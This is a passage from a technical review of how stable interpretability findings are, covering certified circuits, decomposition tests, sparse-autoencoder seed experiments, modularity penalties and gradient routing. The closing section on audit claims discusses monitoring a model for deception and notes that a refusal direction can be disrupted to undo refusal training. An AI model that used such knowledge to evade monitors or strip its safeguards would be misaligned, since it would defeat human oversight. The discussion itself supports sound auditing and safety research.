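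The guarantee also can't cover a move to a new distribution, which replaces all $N$ examples and so takes $N$ edits. By the formula, $p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}$ would have to be at least $1.5-\tau$, which is always more than one half. But $p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}$ is also the probability of deleting every example, so more than half of the searches would have no data. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether certified circuits work on a new distribution.

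A certificate for the fixed-part test would instead have to cover the inputs the circuit runs on. Anani and colleagues describe concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that certifies the faithfulness of a fixed circuit under small changes to its inputs. So far this has been possible only for small models and datasets, and small changes to an image are a much smaller shift than a new distribution.

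### Results on shifted images

For the fixed-part test, Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. They set every channel outside a class's circuit to zero and measured how often the network still named that class. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, settings and weather. These tests use blurred images from ImageNet-C. ImageNet-O shows objects outside the classifier's thousand classes.

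| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones in every row. They also did better than circuits made of all the channels selected in more than half of the 1,000 searches, so the strict threshold improves the circuits more than averaging alone.

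However, the advantage of certified circuits depends on the model and the search method. The table covers circuits found by ranking channels by a measure of relevance. With two other rankings, certified circuits reached only 36 per cent on ImageNet-A, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary ones, and 28 per cent, compared with 24. In a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by no more than about two percentage points.

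The figures are also somewhat optimistic. The ImageNet row uses the same 50 photographs per class as the search. In every row, the team reports the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on that row's test images, so the rows don't describe one fixed set of circuits. Someone inspecting a network would have to choose the size before seeing the new data.

The larger problem is that the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full model classifies 7 per cent of images correctly and the certified circuits classify 94 per cent correctly. Both can be right on at most 7 per cent of images and both wrong on at most 6 per cent. They therefore agree on at most 13 per cent, so predictions of the model's output based on the circuits would be wrong at least 87 per cent of the time.

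Anani and colleagues also report each circuit's accuracy only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from recognising the object and how much from a bias towards one class.

The ImageNet-O results suggest that the circuits' scores partly reflect a bias towards predicting their own class. None of the thousand labels is correct for these images, so a high score presumably means that the circuits predicted the label the dataset files each image under. The certified circuits did so 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the full model. Running each circuit on images of the other 99 classes and counting how often it predicted its own class would measure the bias directly.

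The procedure may also remove channels the model uses. For the class "digital watch", the channels it abstained on mostly respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call these spurious cues, and leaving those channels out made the circuit better at naming watches. But if the full model uses wrists to recognise watches, an accurate account of the model should include that dependence, which an auditor would probably especially want to know about.

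In the repeated-search test, the team ran the search again on each shifted dataset and compared the channels. Certified circuits generally had a higher median Jaccard index than ordinary ones, and their index varied less between classes. The largest gains were on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, though OOD-CV covers only six of the classes. On ImageNet-O, both kinds of circuit varied widely. The comparison uses the circuit size at which the accuracy gap between certified and ordinary circuits was largest. Two random circuits that each hold a third of the channels would have an index of about 0.2.

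### Results on reworded prompts in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, the components are edges, and the team made the test prompts harder by adding distracting clauses. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for instance, the added text describes what the two people did before one gave something to the other.

| Task, with distractors | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Edges kept, ordinary | Edges kept, certified |
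|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| IOI, harder version | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

These results are more convincing than the image ones because the right answer varies between prompts, so a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one. The Greater-Than circuit is the most impressive, since it keeps fewer than 1 per cent of the edges. The IOI circuit keeps about half the model, so it isn't a small part. On the harder version, the circuit is again more accurate than the model, and the two must disagree on at least 12 per cent of prompts.

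The guarantees for these circuits cover between 8 and 59 edits, compared with a single edit for images, but they depend on deletion rates of 0.95 or 0.99, and the search data contain only 100 prompts per task. At a rate of 0.99, a sample contains one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of samples contain none. Since a component has to appear in more than 85 per cent of runs, the largest guarantees must depend on how the procedure handles empty samples.

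The edges found on the original prompts are enough to answer the harder, reworded ones. We don't know whether a search on the reworded prompts would find the same edges, because Anani and colleagues don't report one.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

A set of parts can agree with the full model on most inputs and still fail to match it where the model is least certain. A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs where a tiny change can alter the predicted label. Most test inputs are far from this boundary, so agreement on them is little evidence that the parts have the same boundary as the full model.

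Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore measure disagreement only on inputs near the boundary. They can't calculate the distance to the boundary directly, so they use the margin, the difference between the model's highest and second-highest class scores. They test the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest margins.

A decomposition has to meet three conditions, which they call a contract:

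- **Fidelity:** the combined parts disagree with the original model on at most 10 per cent of the low-margin inputs.
- **Separation:** no two parts have a Jaccard index above 0.5.
- **Reduction:** each part leaves out at least 30 per cent of the units.

The last two rule out trivial solutions, such as using a complete copy of the model for every part.

Their method makes one part for each class, starting from copies of the model. It creates extra inputs near the decision boundary by changing an input until the predicted label flips, then repeatedly taking the midpoint between inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. It then trains a mask for each copy on both ordinary and boundary inputs. The mask removes half the neurons or channels and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. To classify an input, the decomposed model picks the class whose part gives the highest score.

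The detailed results are for BERT-small, a language model that the team trained to sort texts by topic. DBPedia-14 has 14 topics and AG News has four. The table also includes Wanda, an existing method for removing unimportant weights or neurons:

| Data and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, trained masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
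| AG News, trained masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |

The AG News result shows how average agreement can mislead. If the parts made no errors outside the low-margin fifth of the inputs, they would disagree with the model on only about 4 per cent of all inputs. Wanda on single weights reproduces the model almost perfectly near the boundary, but only because all the parts are nearly the same.

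Parts can meet the contract without being separate in the sense an inspector needs. Each part keeps half the units, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.33. The largest overlap is close to this, at 0.36, which means that the two parts share 53 per cent of their units. Counting a unit once for each part that contains it, the 14 parts for DBPedia-14 have seven times as many units as the components they came from.

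The individual parts are also much less reliable than the combination. On DBPedia-14, the part for the worst class disagreed with the original on 51 per cent of low-margin inputs, compared with 1.7 per cent for the part for the best class. The other parts can compensate for such errors when the model picks the highest score, so the worst part alone is a poor guide to how the model recognises that class.

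Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed in this way, but vision models often can't. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-34) and a vision transformer (DeiT-small) on CIFAR-10. Both failed the fidelity condition when the masks removed whole channels or neurons. Masks that removed individual weights could restore fidelity, but only when the parts were nearly identical. They suggest that vision models spread the information about each class over features that many classes share.

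This is weak evidence for a general difference between language and vision. Only one of the two language datasets met the contract, and the paper reports the vision results only as passes or failures, so there are no disagreement rates to compare with BERT's 5.2 and 21.3 per cent. The models also differ in their data and number of classes. Training a vision model and a language model on several datasets each, with matching numbers of classes, would allow a better comparison.

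The test is harder than measuring average accuracy, but it does not search for the worst case. The method creates boundary inputs to help train the masks, while the reported disagreement is measured on low-margin examples from an existing dataset. The method also looks for inputs on which the original model is undecided, rather than inputs on which the parts and the model disagree. A network can be confident about an input and still depend on something outside a part, for example when a rare trigger links two otherwise independent parts. A more direct test would adjust the inputs to increase the disagreement, much as the adversarial search in parameter decomposition adjusts the masks.

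### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers can also examine a network on familiar inputs to predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests this with 270 models trained to classify bracket sequences. The models clustered around different rules for handling unseen sequences, and a model's internal representations of familiar data predicted which rule it would follow.

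Some of these internal structures predicted the rule even when the model didn't use them to carry it out. A structure can therefore help predict how a network will behave without producing that behaviour.

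## Comparing the parts across training runs, fine-tuning and training methods

The tests on new inputs all keep the network's weights fixed. A division into parts may also have to hold in a network from another training run, and testing this requires the experimenter to match the parts of one network to those of the other. Parts can't be matched by position, and a job done by a single neuron in one network may be spread over many neurons in the other.

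### Matching parts between networks

One solution is to align the networks first. The experimenter runs both on the same inputs, correlates the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. Matching the most correlated pair first can lower the average. Suppose neuron A1 has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5, whereas pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing without trying every possibility.

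Weights are harder to compare across networks than activations. A third-layer neuron's incoming weights describe its connections to particular second-layer neurons, so comparing them with another network's weights tells us little until we have matched the second-layer neurons of the two networks.

A matching algorithm will pair up neurons even from networks that have nothing in common. We therefore need to set a minimum similarity for a match and know how similar the best match would be by chance. For example, the closest of 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a given direction.

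The alternative to matching neurons is to compare what the parts do. An experimenter ablates each part in each network, records the losses on the same set of tasks, and matches parts whose losses have a similar pattern. Han and colleagues also avoided matching neurons when they compared six language models. Such comparisons can show that two networks divide their work in the same way, but not that the matched parts work by the same method.

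### The adjusted Rand index

The Jaccard index compares one set with another, but a cut often sorts every neuron into one of several groups, and the numbering of the groups is arbitrary. The adjusted Rand index handles this by looking at pairs of neurons. Let $n$ be the number of neurons, $a_i$ and $b_j$ the sizes of the groups in the first and second cut, and $n_{ij}$ the number of neurons in both group $i$ of the first and group $j$ of the second. Then

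$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}$$

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$S$ is the number of neuron pairs that both cuts place in the same group, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second cuts place in the same group, and $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance for groups of these sizes. The index is 1 for identical cuts and averages 0 for random ones.

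Suppose one cut puts neurons 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in another, and a second cut swaps neurons 4 and 5. Each cut puts 12 of the 28 possible pairs together, and the two cuts share 6 of these pairs. By chance, they would be expected to share 12 × 12/28, or 5.14, so the adjusted Rand index is (6 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14), or 0.125. The index is this low even though six of the eight neurons stayed in the same group.

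The result is similar for larger networks. For a large layer cut in half, the index is about $(2m-1)^2$, where $m$ is the share of neurons that stay in the same half. It is about 0.36 if 80 per cent stay and 0.81 if 95 per cent stay.

Both divisions into modules have to cover the same neurons, so the index suits comparisons of a network before and after fine-tuning, or of two clustering methods applied to one network. For separate training runs, the experimenter has to match the neurons first, and any matching errors lower the index even if the modules correspond.

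### Modules under different random seeds

A training run starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave an early indication of how much the seed affects modules. They assigned each neuron a position in a plane and penalised every connection by its absolute weight times its length. They also occasionally swapped neurons within a layer if this shortened the connections. This produced a sparse network whose modules are visible in a drawing.

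One of their networks learned to add numbers modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours, and formed three parallel modules. They retrained it from the same initial weights plus random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth. The modules mostly kept their positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output were quite different. Noise this small is not far above the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so a rerun with the same seed on different hardware might also change the connections.

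Training with different seeds produced more varied networks. Most had an odd number of modules, and many contained a pattern in which three neurons in one layer feed a single neuron in the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that the modules vote on the answer, which would explain the odd numbers. But removing any one of the three modules in the original network lowered its accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. If each module could compute the answer alone, the remaining two should have been enough, so each module probably supplies only part of the evidence.

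The general arrangement was therefore similar across seeds, but the units and connections differed. The comparison is weak evidence about function, because it relies on drawings of a few small networks and doesn't include ablations of the corresponding modules in each one.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Much larger seed experiments exist for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and often treat them as the model's parts. In the seed experiments, researchers keep the language model fixed and retrain only the autoencoder, so the results show whether the search for parts is stable, not whether two language models have the same parts. Comparing these dictionaries is also easier than comparing parts between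 models, because the dictionaries all describe the same activation space.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that autoencoder training was robust across two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose matched individual features across autoencoders and found less consistency. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

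By this definition, two 32,768-feature autoencoders trained on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42 per cent of their features. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The shared percentage fell with autoencoder size and rose with longer training. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical autoencoder had no match in the other eight.

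Many of these unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The closest feature in a run with another seed responded to something unrelated. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that the same feature would appear in another run.

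Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar one. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Paulo and Belrose used different models and autoencoders with more features. They also defined a match more strictly, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the writing directions.

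The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference. The table shows results for GPT-2 with roughly the same number of features active at a time:

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
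| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The TopK version, which keeps only the strongest features on each input, reproduces the activations best but has the least stable dictionary. This helps to explain earlier reports of more than 90 per cent agreement, which Paulo and Belrose point out came from ReLU autoencoders that also had fewer features. Training a TopK autoencoder for longer reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

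Unstable features also have less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that responds to a rare trigger would hardly affect them.

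### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, if a model uses 20 directions that all lie in one plane, any two non-parallel directions in that plane are enough to describe every point in it. Autoencoders trained with different seeds can therefore learn different directions and reconstruct the activations about equally well.

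They tested this idea on artificial data with 80 features spread across a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. The 80 features reappeared under nearly every seed, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of one seed's unstable features described another seed's unstable features nearly as well as that seed's own did. The subspace is therefore more stable than the individual features. Saha and colleagues similarly found separable subspaces in networks whose neurons were not separable.

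The subspace is large, however, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture 60 per cent of the variance on average. The artificial data also show only that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

The strongest control is a GPT-2 with random weights. Autoencoders trained on it had very few stable features, so the stability in the trained model reflects something the model learned. Automatically generated descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, which makes stability a better safeguard than description quality against finding structure that isn't there.

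Stability can also guide the choice of parts. The team pooled the features from several seeds, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. That result is more useful than the gain in stability, which was bound to follow from choosing features that recur. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

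### Training time and model size

The autoencoder experiments keep the language model fixed, but the model's mechanisms may change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used three standard tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and a fourth task of choosing a pronoun to fit a name. At each of 154 checkpoints, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

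Most of the models learned each task after a similar amount of text, and the attention heads that support the tasks appeared at similar times. Induction heads, for example, appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

The individual heads were less stable. A head could play its role more weakly later in training, or stop playing it, while the model's performance stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues conclude that other heads took over and the algorithm stayed the same. They also found similar algorithms in models of very different sizes. Circuits in larger models had more components, and the set of components tended to be more stable once the circuit had formed, though it could still change late in training.

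In this study, the algorithm persisted, the types of component mostly persisted, and the units often did not. Components of the same type can also have different effects in different models. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the IOI circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2, these heads hurt performance by suppressing the correct name, but in the Pythia models they help by suppressing the wrong one.

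An algorithm described in a few broad steps is more likely to persist than one described in detail. Tigges and colleagues looked for types of head that earlier work had identified, so they could have missed changes outside those types. Some of the change in membership may also come from the search. Their IOI dataset has 70 prompts, and Méloux and colleagues found that about one edge in five of GPT-2's IOI circuit changed when they resampled the data. Repeating the search several times at a single stage of training would show how much membership varies when the model is unchanged.

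### Fine-tuning

Tigges and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, though they cite work by Prakash and others on circuits in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. They suggest that changes during the original training may help explain later ones. But the original training continues on the same broad mixture of text, so a mechanism that was useful at one stage usually remains useful. Fine-tuning changes the data and often the goal, so the mechanism may stop being useful.

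Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in the same position, so an experimenter can test a fine-tuned model in the same two ways as new inputs, by running the old circuit and by searching for a circuit again. Repeated searches in the original model give a baseline for the second test. The experimenter can also copy a part's activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. If the original then shows the new behaviour, the part carries at least some of what fine-tuning changed.

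Fine-tuning can quickly reorganise a network's weights, and greatly change a modularity score based on them, if the training objective rewards it. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with a penalty on connections between four groups of neurons. The share of squared weight inside the groups rose from 24 per cent, about the level expected by chance, to 97 per cent after two passes through the data.

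### Penalising connections between groups

The measure that Golechha and colleagues use, which they call clusterability, is the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside the groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ equal groups, random weights give a clusterability of about $1/k$, and ordinary training doesn't raise it much. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two groups that the team found had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. To produce separate groups, the team subtracts $\lambda C$ from the usual training loss, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors separation. They choose the groups arbitrarily before training, because better starting groups made no lasting difference.

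Squaring the weights penalizes large connections between groups much more than small ones. Suppose a neuron has one connection of weight 1 inside its group and 100 connections of weight 0.05 from other groups. Its clusterability is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. But if all the incoming activations equal 1, the neuron receives five times as much input from the other groups as from its own. A neuron can therefore score high even when other groups strongly influence it through many weak connections.

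The penalty made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that weren't needed to recognise it and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average, so the penalty reduced circuit size by about 38 per cent. The researchers argue that this reflects a real reorganisation, because the penalised connections make up only 0.37 per cent of the network's parameters. But each circuit contains only part of the network, so if the circuits are small, losing those connections could account for more of the reduction than this percentage suggests.

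The penalty did not make the groups more specialised. In the CIFAR-10 network, some groups were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class. For example, one group could recognise trucks with the others switched off, and the network failed on trucks without it. But groups in an ordinary network also specialised in classes. In Gemma, a language model that the team fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised in kinds of question, with or without the penalty.

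The results for GPT-2 are hard to interpret. On about 80 per cent of the examples, no group could make the right prediction by itself, which suggests that the groups still depend on each other. However, the paper's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of a related chart. One is that most examples need particular groups, and the other is that most groups can handle the examples alone.

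The lack of specialisation makes sense because the penalty rewards groups for having few connections within a layer, but not for doing different jobs. Other layers can also mix the groups' outputs again. Béna and Goodman's toy networks could also be modular in structure without their modules specialising in function.

In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the team separated every component completely and the model still solved the task. Its representations of the numbers were very similar to those earlier researchers had found in an ordinary model, which suggests that both models use the same algorithm. The effect on performance is less clear in larger models. The modular version of Gemma did worse on the chemistry questions than the ordinary one, although the paper concludes that performance did not fall. The team doesn't report any later training without the penalty, so we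 don't know whether the groups would stay separate under ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adding noise to the activations

Adding noise during training can encourage a network to separate into groups that nobody chose in advance. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. The networks formed four separate channels when the noise grew with the activations, whether its variance was proportional to the activation, as it roughly is in some biological neurons, or to the activation's square. Networks trained without noise, or with noise of a constant size, mixed the inputs in their hidden layers.

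A mixed network can give the right answer because the contributions from irrelevant inputs cancel. Noise disturbs these contributions separately, so they no longer cancel exactly. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ is its weight to output $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If $\alpha$ is 0, the noise has a constant size and the formula reduces to ordinary L2 regularisation, which does not favour separate channels. If $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, the error is greatest for neurons that are both very active and strongly connected to the output. Qian and colleagues found that adding a similar term to the loss produced separate channels without any noise. Like the energy penalties in Dorrell and colleagues' range theorem, it makes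 some ways of mixing the inputs more expensive than keeping them apart.

The method also found where the channels should not be separated. When the task required the network to combine two of the four inputs first, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the combination came last, only the final layer mixed the channels. Dividing every layer into the same number of parts would not have shown these differences between layers.

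The separation has two drawbacks. In small networks, stronger noise produced clearer channels but larger errors. The data required also grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that a task with $D$ inputs needs on the order of $Dm^D$ examples, where $m$ is the number needed for one input. If $m$ is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples.

With enough data, networks trained with the extra loss term were more robust to noisy activations than networks trained with L2 regularisation. But the tests on new kinds of input used a different type of network, with separate channels built into its design. Qian and colleagues trained these networks to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using points from two opposite quarters of a disc, and tested them on the other two quarters. Most of the modular networks succeeded, while fully connected ones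 made much larger errors. The results show the benefit of having modules, but not that modules produced by noise would bring the same benefit.

Two or three of the 20 modular networks failed on the new quarters because their modules had learned an alternative to the correct solution. In the correct solution, each module squares its input and the network adds the results. In a simple version of the alternative, each module gives the square the same sign as its input, and the network takes the absolute value of the sum. Both solutions give the same answer when the inputs have the same sign, as they always did in training. But if the inputs are 0.7 and −0.7, the alternative modules produce 0.49 and −0.49, which cancel, and the network outputs 1 when the right answer is about 0.14. The networks had the same modules, connections between modules and training data, but the seed changed what the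 modules did, and no test on inputs like those in training would have revealed the difference.

### Short connections in reinforcement learning

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) adapted Liu and colleagues' distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The networks moved an agent around small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to find the correct key out of two. As the penalty increased, separate modules formed for movement along different axes.

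To find the modules automatically, the team clustered the network once by its weights and once by correlations between activations. They then merged groups to make them more isolated and to increase the adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings. This index measures agreement within one network, not between training runs. The paper's formula for the index differs from the standard one and divides by zero when the two clusterings are identical, but this may be a misprint.

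Replacing all of a module's weights with −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. Part of this effect may come from the test itself, because a module that feeds the outputs for one axis will tend to suppress those moves when its weights are strongly negative. The obstacle tasks are more informative. Disabling a module in those tasks did not increase the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules could still make sensible decisions.

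At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average rewards fell by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two- and three-dimensional obstacle tasks, but only 0.8 per cent in the key task. However, the modules in the key task were less separate at that strength. Disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91 per cent, while disabling the other reduced moves along its own axis by only 42 per cent. Both modules also still used the identity of the target key, which the task requires. Liu and colleagues' original method reduced performance slightly on some tasks and more on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, but the error on one mathematical formula rose about elevenfold.

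Soligo and colleagues continued training without the penalty, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether induced separation lasts. After 4 million steps of training, they removed the weakest weights and neurons, then trained the network for another 2 million steps with the penalty off. The modules remained. However, the final networks had about 90 per cent fewer parameters than ordinary ones, so most of the connections that could have joined the modules no longer existed. Restoring those connections at zero and training further would show whether the modules stay separate when the network is able to merge them. The later training also used the same task, so the result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on a new one.

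### Assigning capabilities to chosen weights

In all these methods, training determines what each part does. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, lets the developer decide instead. The developer chooses a set of weights and a set of training examples, and masks the updates so that those examples change only the chosen weights. For instance, a developer could route all the chemistry examples to one group of neurons and later delete that group to remove the network's ability in chemistry. As Soligo and colleagues point out, the developer has to specify both the weights and the data in advance, so developers can't use the method to discover a division nobody has thought of.

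The main risk is leakage, where other weights learn the ability too. This could happen if some chemistry examples lack a label and update the whole network, or if the ability depends on general skills learned from other data. To measure leakage, the developer has to delete the assigned weights and compare the model with a second one that never saw the chemistry examples. If the first model is still better at chemistry, some of the ability has leaked. Equal scores right after deletion don't rule out leakage, because the remaining weights may hold most of what the model needs. The developer should therefore also train both models on a few chemistry examples and check whether the first one learns faster.

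## Judging whether a cut can support an audit claim

An audit claim is a statement about a model's behaviour that an auditor bases on examining one part of the model. For example, a developer who routes chemistry to one group of neurons and then deletes the group will want to say that the model can no longer do chemistry. How stable a cut must be depends on the claim it is used to support.

### Four kinds of claim

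In the table, X is any behaviour an auditor cares about, such as deceiving a user.

| Claim | What would refute it | Stability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This part contributes to X | Ablating the part affects X no more than ablating random parts of the same size | The average effect recurs on new samples of the same kind of input |
| X happens only here | Another part produces X on some input | The part's membership and function hold on every input, and the rest of the network never does the job, even when this part is inactive |
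| If this part is quiet, X is not happening | X occurs while the part is quiet | The link between the part's activity and X holds wherever X can occur, including on unusual inputs and inputs that someone has chosen |
| Removing this part removes X | Someone gets X out of the ablated model | The effect of ablation holds on every input, and under fine-tuning if anyone can train the model further |

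The second claim implies the third and fourth, but neither of them implies the second. Removing the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found would remove almost any ability, although few abilities are located there. Inactivity in a part can also be a good sign that X is absent, even if the part doesn't cause X. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, points out that it may be hard to separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. A monitor that flags both would still catch the mechanisms that cause deception.

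Refusals are an example of the fourth claim. The review describes 2024 work by Arditi and others, who found a single direction in the activations of chat models that helps cause them to refuse harmful requests. Interfering with that direction can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Someone who wants to misuse the model can exploit this, but it doesn't show that the decision to refuse happens only along that direction.

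An auditor of one fixed model needs the cut to hold across inputs but not across the model's training seeds, because the claim is about one set of weights. The random seed used in the search for the cut still matters, because if a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the same model with a different seed, finds different features, one of them may be another place where X happens.

Developers often update a model after an audit, and the result still holds only if the part keeps its function after fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to existing representations and circuits, which gives some hope that parts survive an update. But the same evidence suggests that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse, so a shallow change to the network can greatly change its behaviour. It is safest to repeat the test on the updated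 model, which usually takes much less work than repeating the search.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor claims that X does not happen when a certain part is quiet. A failure is an input on which the part is quiet but X happens. The auditor draws 300 inputs independently from a testing distribution and finds no failures.

If a fraction $p$ of inputs in that distribution are failures, each test passes with probability $1-p$, and all 300 pass with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

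$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, the tests would find no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. For other numbers of tests $n$, the bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The inputs in deployment may have a different distribution. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing, $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $F$ the set of inputs that are failures. If no input is more than 20 times as frequent in deployment as in testing, then $Q(x) \le 20\,P(x)$ for every $x$, and the failure rate in deployment is

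$$q = \sum_{x\in F} Q(x) \;\le\; 20\sum_{x\in F} P(x) = 20\,p \;\le\; 0.20$$

The rate reaches this limit if every failing input becomes 20 times as common. The condition also excludes any deployment input that could never occur in testing, since 20 times zero is zero. An auditor has to justify the factor of 20 from knowledge of how people will use the model, because 300 samples provide very little information about how often rare inputs occur.

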